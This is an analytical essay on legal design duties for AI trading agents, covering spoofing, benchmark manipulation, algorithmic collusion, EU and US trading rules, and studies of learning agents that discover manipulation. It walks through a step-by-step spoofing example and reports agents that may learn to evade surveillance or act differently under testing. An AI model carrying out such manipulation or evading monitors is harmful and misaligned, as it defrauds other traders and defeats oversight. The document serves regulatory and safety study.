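# Design duties for AI trading agents: limiting objectives, actions and training to prevent market manipulation and collusion

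## Trading agents, market manipulation and the idea of a design duty

A trading agent is software that chooses and places orders on a financial market itself, either by following a rule learned from experience or by prompting a language model. In most trading programs, a person wrote the strategy. The builders of a learning agent instead specify a goal, usually profit, and use training to find a strategy that achieves it. Some profitable strategies are illegal. If training arrives at one of them, other traders lose money just as they would to a dishonest human, but perhaps nobody at the firm planned it, and much of the law on market manipulation depends on what somebody planned.

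One answer is a design duty, which is a legal obligation on how a firm builds, trains and tests such an agent, as distinct from a ban on particular conduct by the agent. The duty would fall on the deployer, the firm that puts the agent into a live market, whether or not that firm trained the model. How well it could work depends on how markets operate and how agents learn, so those topics come first.

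### An order book, and how to spoof it

Most large exchanges match trades through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A trader can accept the best available price immediately or add an order to the book, where it waits behind earlier orders at the same price. Traders can cancel their waiting orders, and on most exchanges they can see the sizes of orders but not who placed them. The middle column below shows a small book for a share trading at about $100.

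| Price | Book at the start | Book after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100.04 | empty | sell 5,000 |
| 100.03 | sell 500 | sell 5,500 |
| 100.02 | sell 400 | sell 5,400 |
| 100.01 | sell 300 | sell 300 |
| 100.00 | buy 300 | buy 300 |
| 99.99 | buy 400 | buy 900 |
| 99.98 | buy 500 | buy 500 |

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The following example shows how it could work in this order book.

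1. The spoofer places a buy order for 500 shares at 99.99. This order is genuine.
2. The spoofer adds three sell orders of 5,000 shares each, at 100.02, 100.03 and 100.04, and means to cancel all of them. They sit behind the 300 shares on offer at 100.01, so a stray buyer will probably not reach them.
3. Other traders now see 16,200 shares for sale and only 1,700 wanted. Many programs treat such an imbalance as a sign that the price will fall. The trader bidding 100.00 cancels, and a nervous holder sells 900 shares at 99.99, the best bid left. Of these, 500 go to the spoofer.
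4. The spoofer cancels the 15,000 false shares, and the best prices drift back to 100.00 and 100.01.
5. Now the same trick runs in reverse: a genuine order to sell 500 shares at 100.02, and three false buy orders of 5,000 each at 99.99, 99.98 and 99.97. The seller at 100.01 withdraws, and a buyer afraid of missing the rise pays 100.02 for 900 shares, the spoofer's 500 among them.
6. The spoofer cancels the false buy orders.

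The spoofer bought 500 shares at 99.99 and sold them at 100.02, a profit of $15 before fees, and none of the 30,000 false shares traded. An honest trader who waited in line to buy at 100.00 and sell at 100.01 would have made $5. These sums are small, but a program can repeat the cycle all day. Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case* reports that the traders in the first spoofing case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, made about $1.4 million. Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* describes a variant in which the trader sells the share short before layering the false sell orders, then profits from the fall in price.

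In benchmark manipulation, a trader moves a reference price that determines what other contracts pay. Many contracts pay out according to a closing price, or an index that an agency computes from trades in a set period. A trader who holds enough of those contracts can profit by moving the reference price, even after the cost of the trades that move it. Traders call one form of this "banging the close".

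Algorithmic collusion can occur without any false orders. Two market-making agents owned by rival firms may each learn that the other will match any better price, and both may settle on prices that earn them more profit than competition would. The firms never made an agreement, which competition law ordinarily requires for a finding of collusion.

### How an agent learns to trade

The usual method behind a learned strategy is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Take a market-making agent, whose business is to stand ready to buy and sell and to live on the gap between the two prices. Many times a second it receives an observation: the prices and sizes in the book, recent trades, and the number of shares it holds. It then picks an action from its action space, the set of orders, changes and cancellations open to it. After each step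 it receives a reward, which might be

reward = change in (cash + shares held × mid-price) − λ × (shares held)²

where the mid-price lies halfway between the best bid and the best offer, and λ sets the charge for the risk of holding a large position. The policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. In practice it is often a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Over a great many simulated trading sessions, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more probable.

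The formula has no term for honesty. Over a full cycle in the example book, ordinary market making on 500 shares adds $5 to the total and the spoofing sequence adds $15, before a similar charge for risk. Placing a large order and cancelling it are both ordinary actions that cost nothing. If the training market reacts to large orders as the traders in step 3 did, training can make the whole sequence more likely, even though no line of code describes it.

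A trading agent built on a language model, by contrast, uses a model that its provider has already trained for general purposes, mostly on text. The deployer writes instructions in ordinary language, supplies prices and news, and connects the model to tools that submit orders. The agent doesn't need a reward function for trading because the prompt states its goal, and a change in the prompt's wording can change its trades. It also doesn't have to discover spoofing by trial and error, since descriptions of spoofing are common in the kind of text these models are trained on. Such agents tend to be slow by exchange standards, so they are better suited to deciding what to buy than to managing quotes by the millisecond.

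### What the law counts as manipulation

In section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress added three bans to US law on futures and swaps, with different requirements for the trader's state of mind. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the regulator interprets them. First, traders may not "violate" bids or offers, for example by buying above the lowest price on offer, whatever their intent. Second, they may not show intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period. This ban covers banging the close and extends to the windows that price agencies use for their indices, but a large effect on the settlement price does not by itself prove the offence. Third, traders may not engage in spoofing, which the statute defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". For spoofing, the CFTC requires a degree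 of intent beyond recklessness.

The trader need only have intended to cancel the order, since the CFTC refused to add a requirement that the trader meant to manipulate the price. A single episode can break the law. But cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful, as when a trader withdraws the rest of a partly filled order. To tell the two apart, the regulator looks at the market context, the trader's pattern of orders and how often those orders were filled.

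Older and broader provisions apply alongside these bans. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids manipulative devices and price manipulation. Fines for manipulation can reach $1 million or three times the gain, according to the text summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §9*. To prove price manipulation, the authorities have traditionally had to show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused the artificial price and specifically intended to. For shares, the main provisions are sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. To prove spoofing under any of these laws, the authorities must show that the trader intended to cancel orders before execution, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*.

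The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 defines manipulation first by its effects. An order is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an artificial level. A trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it and conformity with an accepted market practice. The regulation expressly mentions algorithmic trading and also covers manipulating the calculation of a benchmark. The United Kingdom kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU. In both places, a regulator can impose civil penalties without proving intent, but the criminal offences still depend on the accused's state of mind.

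### The intent problem

Michael Coscia, the trader in the CFTC's first spoofing case, was later tried criminally, and his trial shows how intent can be proved when a person designs the strategy. Coscia had commissioned a program that placed small orders on one side of the order book and large ones on the other, with instructions for cancelling the large ones. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. The jury convicted him, and on appeal the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Coscia* (2017) that the spoofing ban was clear enough to give fair notice of what it punishes.

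Suppose instead that a reinforcement-learning agent sends the same orders. Its developers told it to maximize profit with a penalty for risk. No specification mentions decoys, and no programmer can testify about them. The policy may not contain a plan either. When it places 5,000 shares at 100.02, it computes probabilities for that moment only, and it later cancels based on a new computation from a new observation. This is hard to reconcile with one reading of the statute. *Was That Trader Really Spoofing?*, by the law firm Thompson Coburn, argues that Congress made spoofing a crime of specific intent, which only "an unqualified intention to cancel" can satisfy. An analyst could use the agent's logs to estimate how likely it was to cancel the order when it placed it. But honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices move, so a high probability would not distinguish a spoofer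 from them.

Azzutti and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that self-learning agents can discover both old and new forms of market abuse without instruction. They add that when the model is a "black box", whose behaviour its own developers cannot fully predict or explain, causation as well as intent becomes hard to prove, because it is hard to trace the harm to any particular choice that a person made.

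The gap exists, but it is narrower than the phrase "black box" suggests. It is widest for the first episodes, before anyone at the firm has looked at what the agent is doing. If a compliance officer sees the pattern and lets the agent keep trading, that decision supplies much of the missing mental element. For conduct around the market close, recklessness is enough anyway. European regulators can act on the misleading signal alone, but they must still decide what makes a signal false. The natural answer, that the trader did not really want to trade, again depends on a mental state.

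Dropping intent from the US ban altogether would risk prohibiting legitimate trading. When the CFTC consulted on its guidance, the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, objected that without a test of manipulative intent many legitimate practices are "objectively indistinguishable" from the forbidden ones. The association was arguing for its members, but the example order book partly supports its objection, because a large sell order cancelled after half a second looks the same whether the trader was bluffing or changed plans in response to news.

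### Trading agents in late 2026

Few firms yet let such software trade freely. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises conduct in UK markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents of some kind. Most of this use was decision support. Some 46% of firms had systems that execute actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades.

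Other reports also describe limited autonomy for AI in trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reports that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in another survey had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy. Human traders think that agentic traders are a long way off and cite the risk of rogue agents, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

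These figures are probably incomplete. The UK figures are self-reported, and a firm asked about "AI agents" may not count a learned component inside an execution algorithm it has run for years. The share of firms is also a poor guide to the share of orders, since a few very fast firms can account for much of an exchange's traffic. Supervisors are already concerned. In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of standing offers that other traders rely on (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

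Low use is arguably a reason to settle the rules now, while firms can still build to them.

### What a design duty would regulate

A design duty shifts the legal question from the purpose of the agent's orders to what the deployer did beforehand. The duty could cover the agent's reward, for instance by requiring a penalty for orders that move the price and are then cancelled. It could limit the agent's actions, so that the agent in the example could never have offered 15,000 shares for sale while trying to buy 500. It could also govern the training environment, which is the real or simulated market where the agent learns what is profitable. Finally, it could require testing, in which the deployer or an outsider searches for conditions under which the agent manipulates the market.

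A design duty must pass three tests to be useful as law. First, a regulator must be able to specify it precisely enough that two engineers reading the rule would build much the same thing. "The reward must not favour manipulation" fails this test because it leaves "manipulation" undefined, while a cap on order size passes easily but may also restrict honest market makers. Second, someone must be able to verify compliance from code, logs or the agent's behaviour, without relying on the deployer's word. Third, an authority must be able to enforce the duty by finding the responsible firm within its jurisdiction and imposing a penalty that outweighs the profit from manipulation.

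## The proposals, and what trading rules already require

Jonathan Hall outlined much of a design duty in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter in May 2024, well before his warning of November 2026. Hall (2024) imagined two trading agents built on neural networks. "Val" looks for assets whose price differs from their fair value. "Flo" studies the other traders, predicts what they will do next and trades on the prediction. Flo raises the worry about market abuse. If its builders train it for profit among other learning agents, it may learn that unstable markets are the most profitable, and then act to make a shock larger. Nobody would notice this incentive until a shock came.

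Hall gave these views as his own and was describing a possible future. He mentioned a survey by the Dutch markets regulator in which proprietary trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly as simple regressions.

### Training an agent on the rule book

Hall wanted firms to train such agents extensively and test them in sandboxes, closed test environments, that contain several agents. In live use, firms would set risk limits and stop-loss limits, which cut a position after a set loss, and give a human a kill switch. Stress tests would search for inputs that make an agent behave badly, because a tiny change in input can abruptly change a neural network's output. They would also look for hidden goals, such as Flo's preference for instability. Testing would continue after launch because a network that learns from new data can lose what it learned before, and other agents can affect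 what it learns.

He also described a more cautious design in which deep learning finds new trading signals and a conventional, more predictable algorithm trades on them. He understood that some firms already used this design.

Hall argued that the training itself must make the agent's behaviour consistent with the regulatory rule book. He based this on a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model judges its own output against a written "constitution" and learns from the result. He suggested that regulators or trading venues could require an agent like Flo to incorporate their rule book, but doubted that regulators needed to do so. They already hold trading managers to the conduct rules, so managers "should already be implicitly using the rule book in training". He expected each firm to fit the rules to its own models, and thought a market-wide discussion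 of best practice might help.

A legal requirement to "incorporate the rule book" would be hard to apply to a reinforcement-learning agent. Unlike a language model, an agent that takes in only prices and order sizes can't read a rule, so an engineer must first turn each rule into a term in the reward or a filter on orders. The rule on spoofing depends on an intention to cancel, so the engineer, like a prosecutor, must find a way to identify that intention. Two firms could both follow the mandate in good faith and build very different agents.

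Hall's reason for doubting the mandate is not conclusive either. Under UK law, a regulator can hold a senior manager responsible for a firm's breach if the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. There is little established practice on which steps are reasonable for an agent that teaches itself to trade, and a design standard could fill that gap. Hall took a stricter line than the statute. He argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for whatever the difference between them causes, and cannot use as a defence that the model departed from a simplified explanation of it.

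One of his warnings applies to any version of the duty. Tests must establish whether an agent gives weight to compliance itself or has only learned to avoid getting caught. Suppose a firm penalises its agent in training whenever the surveillance software raises an alert. The agent may stop manipulating, or it may learn to manipulate in ways the software misses, and the number of alerts would be the same either way.

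### The life-cycle proposal and the EU's AI Act

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl propose rules that cover the whole life cycle of an AI trading system. Such rules suit a self-learning agent because its conduct depends on choices the firm makes at different times, and a rule that applied only at deployment would come after most of them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes design duties of roughly this kind, but not on trading. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risk throughout each system's life, govern the data used in training, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate and robust. To be high-risk, a system must either be a product, or a safety component of a product, under listed EU safety laws, or have a use that appears in the Act's Annex III. Trading isn't among the financial uses in the annex as adopted, which are assessing the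 creditworthiness of individuals and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

The European Commission can add uses to the annex, but only in areas the annex already covers, and only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights about as seriously as the uses already listed. Spoofing harms other traders and makes prices less reliable, so it fits that test poorly. Bringing trading agents into the high-risk category would probably take new legislation. For now, the EU rules that matter most are those on algorithmic trading.

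### What the EU requires of trading algorithms

The details are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the Commission adopted in 2016 under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms. The United Kingdom carried the regulation into its own law when it left the EU. The regulation applies to algorithms whether a person wrote the strategy or a machine learned it.

Under the text adopted in 2016, a firm's duties begin before its algorithm reaches the market. Article 5 requires firms to establish methods for developing and testing algorithms, and to have a person designated by senior management authorise each deployment or substantial update. The methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, complies with the firm's obligations and the venue's rules, and does not contribute to disorderly trading, even in stressed markets. Article 6 adds a technical check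 that the algorithm works properly with the venue's systems. Under Article 7, the firm must test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from the one it trades in. Article 8 requires a cautious launch, with preset limits on the number of instruments and venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on positions.

Other articles govern the algorithm in use:

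- Article 12 requires a kill function that can immediately cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders.
- Article 13 requires automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. The system must be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day where the process is partly manual.
- Article 15 requires pre-trade limits, which are checks on price, size and message rate that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange.
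- Article 16 requires real-time monitoring for disorderly trading, with alerts within five seconds.

The firm must also assess and validate its systems once a year and write a report (Article 9). The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months (Article 10). A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made (Article 11). A firm that buys its software from someone else remains fully responsible (Article 4).

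In the example order book, each of the spoofing agent's false orders is worth about $500,000, and a full cycle takes 14 messages (eight orders and six cancellations). Firms set limits on order value and message rate mainly to catch typing errors and runaway programs, and a large firm's limits could easily let all of this through. The annual stress test checks whether a system can handle heavy traffic, and a spoofing agent may do that very well. Surveillance should catch the pattern, but perhaps not until the following morning, after the agent has repeated it for a full day.

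Article 5 is more promising. On a plain reading, it requires a firm's methods to prevent an agent from behaving in an unintended manner, which includes spoofing when nobody meant it to. Article 17 of MiFID II goes further, requiring controls to ensure that trading systems cannot serve any purpose contrary to the Market Abuse Regulation. The word "purpose" may revive the argument about intent. Even so, the EU arguably already has a very general design duty.

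The regulation leaves the method almost entirely to the firm. No article specifies how the traders in a test market should respond to the agent's orders, how hard the firm must search for manipulation, or what result counts as a failure. A firm could test its agent against a replay of yesterday's orders, in which no trader reacts to the agent, and find no worrying effect on prices.

### What the United States requires

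The main US rules place their duties on brokers and exchanges, so they often reach the deployer only indirectly. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to a market, including when their customers trade through that access. They must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have a price or size that looks erroneous, or break any rule that must be met before an order is entered. The broker or dealer must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with some exceptions, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

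These checks apply to individual orders or to orders over a short period. A spoofer's large sell order at 100.02 passes them because it is ordinary on its own. The rule also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of executed trades. In the example, those reports would show the two small genuine trades and none of the false orders.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, comes closer to addressing the agent's design in its 2015 Regulatory Notice 15-09. It recommends that people from different parts of the firm assess a trading strategy's risks together, that developers test code away from the live system, that new strategies start small, and that compliance staff talk to the developers. The notice is guidance on supervision and creates no new legal requirement, although a firm that ignored it would find it harder to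 defend its supervision after an incident. In 2017 FINRA also began requiring the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying algorithmic strategies in equities to register. This gives investigators a named person to question, which is useful when an agent learned its strategy in training.

For futures, the CFTC adopted its electronic trading risk principles in 2020, after abandoning a proposal that would have given it access to firms' source code. The principles apply to exchanges, which must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies, apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Disruption here means roughly that trading stops working as it should, so a patient spoofer who earns $15 a cycle does not cause one.

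None of these rules sets out, in anything like the detail of the EU regulation, how a hedge fund must test its own agent.

### What a design duty would add

The table compares the existing rules with what a full design duty might contain.

| Part of the agent or process | Existing rules | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | No specific requirement | A term or constraint that makes manipulation unprofitable in training |
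| Action space | Limits on price, size and message rate (EU Article 15, SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Limits on combinations of orders, such as large offers opposite a small bid |
| Training market | No specific requirement | Standards for how the simulated traders react to the agent |
| Tests before use | Tests for unintended behaviour and disorder, away from live trading (EU Articles 5 and 7) | A deliberate search for manipulation and collusion, with a standard for failure |
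| Changes | Review of material changes (EU Article 11) | A definition that covers retraining and continued learning |
| Surveillance | Alerts by the next trading day (EU Article 13) | A duty to correct or withdraw the agent after a confirmed alert |

In the rows on testing, changes and surveillance, EU regulators could achieve much of what is proposed by issuing guidance on existing duties. The guidance would apply to firms they already supervise, and Article 17 of MiFID II lets them ask a firm for details of its strategies, limits and tests. The proposals in the rows on reward and training would involve supervisors in decisions that firms have so far made alone. A badly written rule could also do the most damage there, because an honest market maker's agent learns from the same reward and simulated market as a dishonest one's. The United States would need to change more in every row, and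 would first have to decide whether the duty should bind the deployer directly.

### Where officials stood in 2026

American regulators were still discussing the issue. In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables and set the first, on AI and agentic finance, for 28 October. One of its two sessions would consider whether and how the agency's framework applies when autonomous agents transact for market participants. The agenda included no proposals for new rules, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

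In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank did find a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators. But in an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England (2026) listed AI in financial markets among four areas to monitor, though it judged that financial firms had not yet adopted the more advanced forms of AI.

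On 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told a European Central Bank conference that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that a human could not realistically approve everything such agents do (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

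That reading is fair, but Breeden committed the Bank to very little. She said more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability "may be needed". On trading, she raised research questions, which the Bank is studying with simulated markets. One is whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Another is whether an agent's objective function could include public policy objectives.

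This second idea would in effect regulate the reward, and it is more ambitious than a penalty for spoofing. A policy objective such as financial stability depends on what every other trader does, and a single agent can see only a small part of that. Breeden also mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use, which matters for any duty that relies on a test before launch.

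By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Algorithmic trading firms in the EU and the UK have had to have their own kill function since 2018. A market-wide switch of the kind Breeden raised would be a larger step.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a talk at a workshop on quantitative finance, which the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as "Principals and Agents". In economics, that phrase refers to the problem of getting a delegate to act in the interest of whoever appointed it. The warning Jakubowski reported the next day came thirteen months after Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk, though it still concerned what agents could do.

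Two weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee thought systemically important functions still made limited use of such agents, but it wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give them. About 22% of firms in the Bank's October survey had already introduced systems with "conditional autonomy", a step beyond acting within fixed restrictions. The Bank has also contributed to a list of 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The practices overlap with a design duty because they cover testing, model governance, management oversight and incidents,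 but they apply to AI in finance generally.

Business Quarter reports the committee's assessment that harmful swings in deposits and investments could arise even where each system works as its owners intended, because many agents respond to similar information. Under any duty that examines agents one at a time, every deployer could therefore pass its own tests while the market still became less stable.

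## How the training market decides whether an agent learns to manipulate

An agent can learn to move prices only if something in its training market responds to its orders. Neither EU nor US rules specify the training market.

Firms usually evaluate a strategy by backtesting: replaying recorded prices and calculating what the strategy would have earned. In a replay, the traders whom the spoofer fooled in the example order book would repeat what they did on the recorded day, whatever the spoofer did. The 15,000 false shares would bring no seller to 99.99 and earn nothing, so training wouldn't favour placing them.

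The best-known response that a training market can include is price impact, the change in price that an agent's own orders cause.

### Agents that move prices by trading

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, put the same profit-seeking program into a market where its trades moved the price and one where they didn't. The simulated market had one stock and 900 programmed traders, whose orders depended on the stock's fundamental value, the recent price trend and chance. At each of 800 moments, the program could buy one share, sell one or do nothing. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters the best solutions so far, searched for the most profitable list of 800 decisions. The search used 15 million simulated markets.

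The winning list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price above fundamental value. The other traders, whose rules were partly trend-following, then kept the price rising with little further help, and the program sold its shares to them at a profit. When Mizuta fixed the prices so that the program's trades had no effect, the search instead produced ordinary bargain hunting, in which the program bought while the price was below fundamental value. Mizuta suggested that the law might require builders to prevent their systems from manipulating markets.

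All 15 million markets used the same random numbers, and Mizuta ran the search only once. The search therefore produced a list of trades fitted to one day, not a policy that could react to a new one. The result shows that manipulation can be the most profitable strategy in a responsive market, but it doesn't show how easily a practical agent would find it.

Two studies from July 2026 trained neural networks that react to what they observe. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated one large institution and 20,000 small traders who tend to buy after prices rise. A small network decided how much the institution would buy and sell each day. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network to raise the institution's portfolio return over 2,000 trading days.

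The trained agent repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, sold over the next 130 days and then waited for about 28. It made money in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7%. Buying and holding lost 33.4%, because prices in this market drift back to fundamental value. A simpler network without memory also learned the cycle. Some training runs included a bonus for completing cycles, but agents rewarded only for their final return still completed 6 to 11 cycles.

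However, the institution started with capital equal to a quarter of the value of all the stock's tradable shares. Very few firms could match that in a widely traded company.

### How a round trip can pay

Buying shares and then selling them can be profitable in these markets because price impact usually grows more slowly than order size. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves the price by 1 cent, and impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order for 1,600 shares moves it by 4 cents. Suppose also that each order trades at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader buys 100 shares 16 times, then sells all 1,600 at once. The table compares the outcome with that in a market where impact is proportional to order size.

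| | Square-root impact | Proportional impact |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the 16 purchases | 16 cents above the start | 16 cents above the start |
| Price after the sale | 12 cents above | back at the start |
| Average purchase price | 8 cents above | 8 cents above |
| Average sale price | 14 cents above | 8 cents above |
| Profit | $96 | $0 |

The formula a developer picks for price impact can therefore determine whether there is any manipulation to learn. Zhou and colleagues found that proportional impact eliminated the self-sustaining cycles. This does not guarantee honest trading, because they showed the result in a simplified set of equations, without training a new agent, and also found that agents could profit where no sustained cycle existed.

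Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested how much experience an agent needs to learn manipulation. Their agent made 21 trades per episode and had to start and finish with no shares, in a market where large orders moved the price much less per share than small ones. After only 500 episodes, it had learned to buy steadily in the first 20 trades and sell everything in the last. Its profit depended on how much the price also moved at random. At a realistic volatility, based on Microsoft shares in 2018, neither the agent nor a strategy calculated from the true impact formula made a statistically significant profit in 1,000 test runs. At less than a fifth of that volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit.

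This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the agent discovered the strategy itself. The reward formula credited the agent for buying, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first. Both patterns are profitable under this impact formula if the agent has to close its position at the end, so the setup partly explains the result.

Random price movements give a live market some protection against agents learning to manipulate, because an agent there must pay for every experiment. A simulator offers much less protection, because developers can run it millions of times or, like Mizuta, reuse the same random numbers.

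### Agents that mislead without trading

Spoofing depends on other traders responding to orders rather than trades, because the false orders usually never trade. For an agent to learn it, the simulated market must contain traders who read the order book. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, modelled some traders who ignore the book and others who use it to predict prices. An agent trained only among traders who ignore the book could not mislead any of them with false orders.

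In an early experiment, *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave an agent spoofing as a ready-made action. They represented a growing portfolio as a small grid, with an obstacle that stood for a shortage of willing sellers, and assumed that spoofing moved the obstacle. Spoofing was among the best actions in most positions on the grid, but the researchers had also chosen a grid on which manipulation could be profitable. In a separate simulation with stock index prices, spoofing returned 7.68% on average over 92 days, against 6.85% for honest active trading, but results for each strategy varied by about 6 percentage points. The experiment showed that software trained for profit will use spoofing if it is supplied as an action and it works.

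Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when an agent would assemble the manipulation itself from ordinary orders. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, gives the full model. A market-making agent observes how many shares it holds and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The model measures this as

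imbalance = (size at best bid − size at best offer) / (size at best bid + size at best offer)

and calls the book buy-heavy above 1/3 and sell-heavy below −1/3. The agent can place a small or large waiting order on either side, trade immediately or do nothing. Its reward has much the same form as the example market maker's, including the charge on holdings.

A sequence of actions from this set can be manipulative even though no single action is. For example, an agent that wants to sell its shares can make the order book lopsided with a large buy order and, at the next step, offer the shares to the buyers this attracts. The table uses Nasdaq data for April 2023 to show the possible gain. It gives the chance that an order waiting at the best price in Apple shares traded within one second.

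| State of the order book | Buy order | Sell order |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| Neutral | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Buy-heavy | 11.8% | 19.1% |

Cartea and colleagues proved that if these chances follow roughly this pattern, and a large order is likely enough to tilt the book, the most profitable strategy includes manipulation for some range of the charge on holdings. They found that the conditions on these chances held for Apple, Amazon and Intel, whether the agent acted every five seconds, every second or every half second. A high enough charge on holdings removes the manipulation, because the large order might trade and leave the agent with more shares to be charged for. The manipulation also disappears as the gap between the best bid and offer shrinks to zero.

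For some settings, the agent earns more if the large order trades, because it can then quickly resell the shares in the tilted book. García Arenas does not count these cases as spoofing, and they would be hard to bring under the US ban, which depends on intent to cancel.

The proof concerns the best possible strategy, so it applies to an agent only if training comes close to finding that strategy. It also assumes that a misleading order changes other traders' behaviour as much as the imbalances in the data did, though many of those imbalances presumably came from honest orders. Traders who learned to distrust sudden large orders would weaken the effect.

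In the model, the mid-price moves up or down at random whatever the agent does. The agent profits only because its orders change how soon its other orders trade. A rule that only banned price impact from training would therefore not prevent this form of manipulation.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

An agent can also manipulate a benchmark without misleading anyone, as long as its trades are used to calculate it. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market with one manipulator, who had outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from the market's trades. The other traders had no stake in the benchmark and followed simple fixed rules. The manipulator used either rules of the same kind or a strategy generated by deep reinforcement learning.

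Manipulation reduced the manipulator's earnings in the market but increased its gain on the benchmark by more. The traders as a group also earned less in the market, and investors whose benchmark positions were opposite to the manipulator's lost as well. Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, had found the same pattern when every trader followed simple rules and none learned. The incentive therefore came from the outside holdings, not from learning.

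### A duty to train without any response

Mizuta's comparison suggests that the simplest duty on training is to allow only replayed data. To cover the Nasdaq case as well, the rule would have to bar any training market in which the agent's orders can change later prices, other traders' orders or the chance that its other orders are filled.

An inspector could check this by running the training software twice with the same random numbers, adding large orders from the agent in the second run. If the later market data or the agent's other trades differed, the firm would have broken the rule. The firm would need to keep the software and its settings, because the inspector could not tell from the finished neural network which market it trained in.

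Developers could break the rule by accident. A replay still needs a formula for when the agent's waiting orders would have traded. If a developer fits this formula to chances like those in the Apple table, and the formula counts the agent's own large order as part of the imbalance, the agent could learn to tilt the order book even though every price came from a recording.

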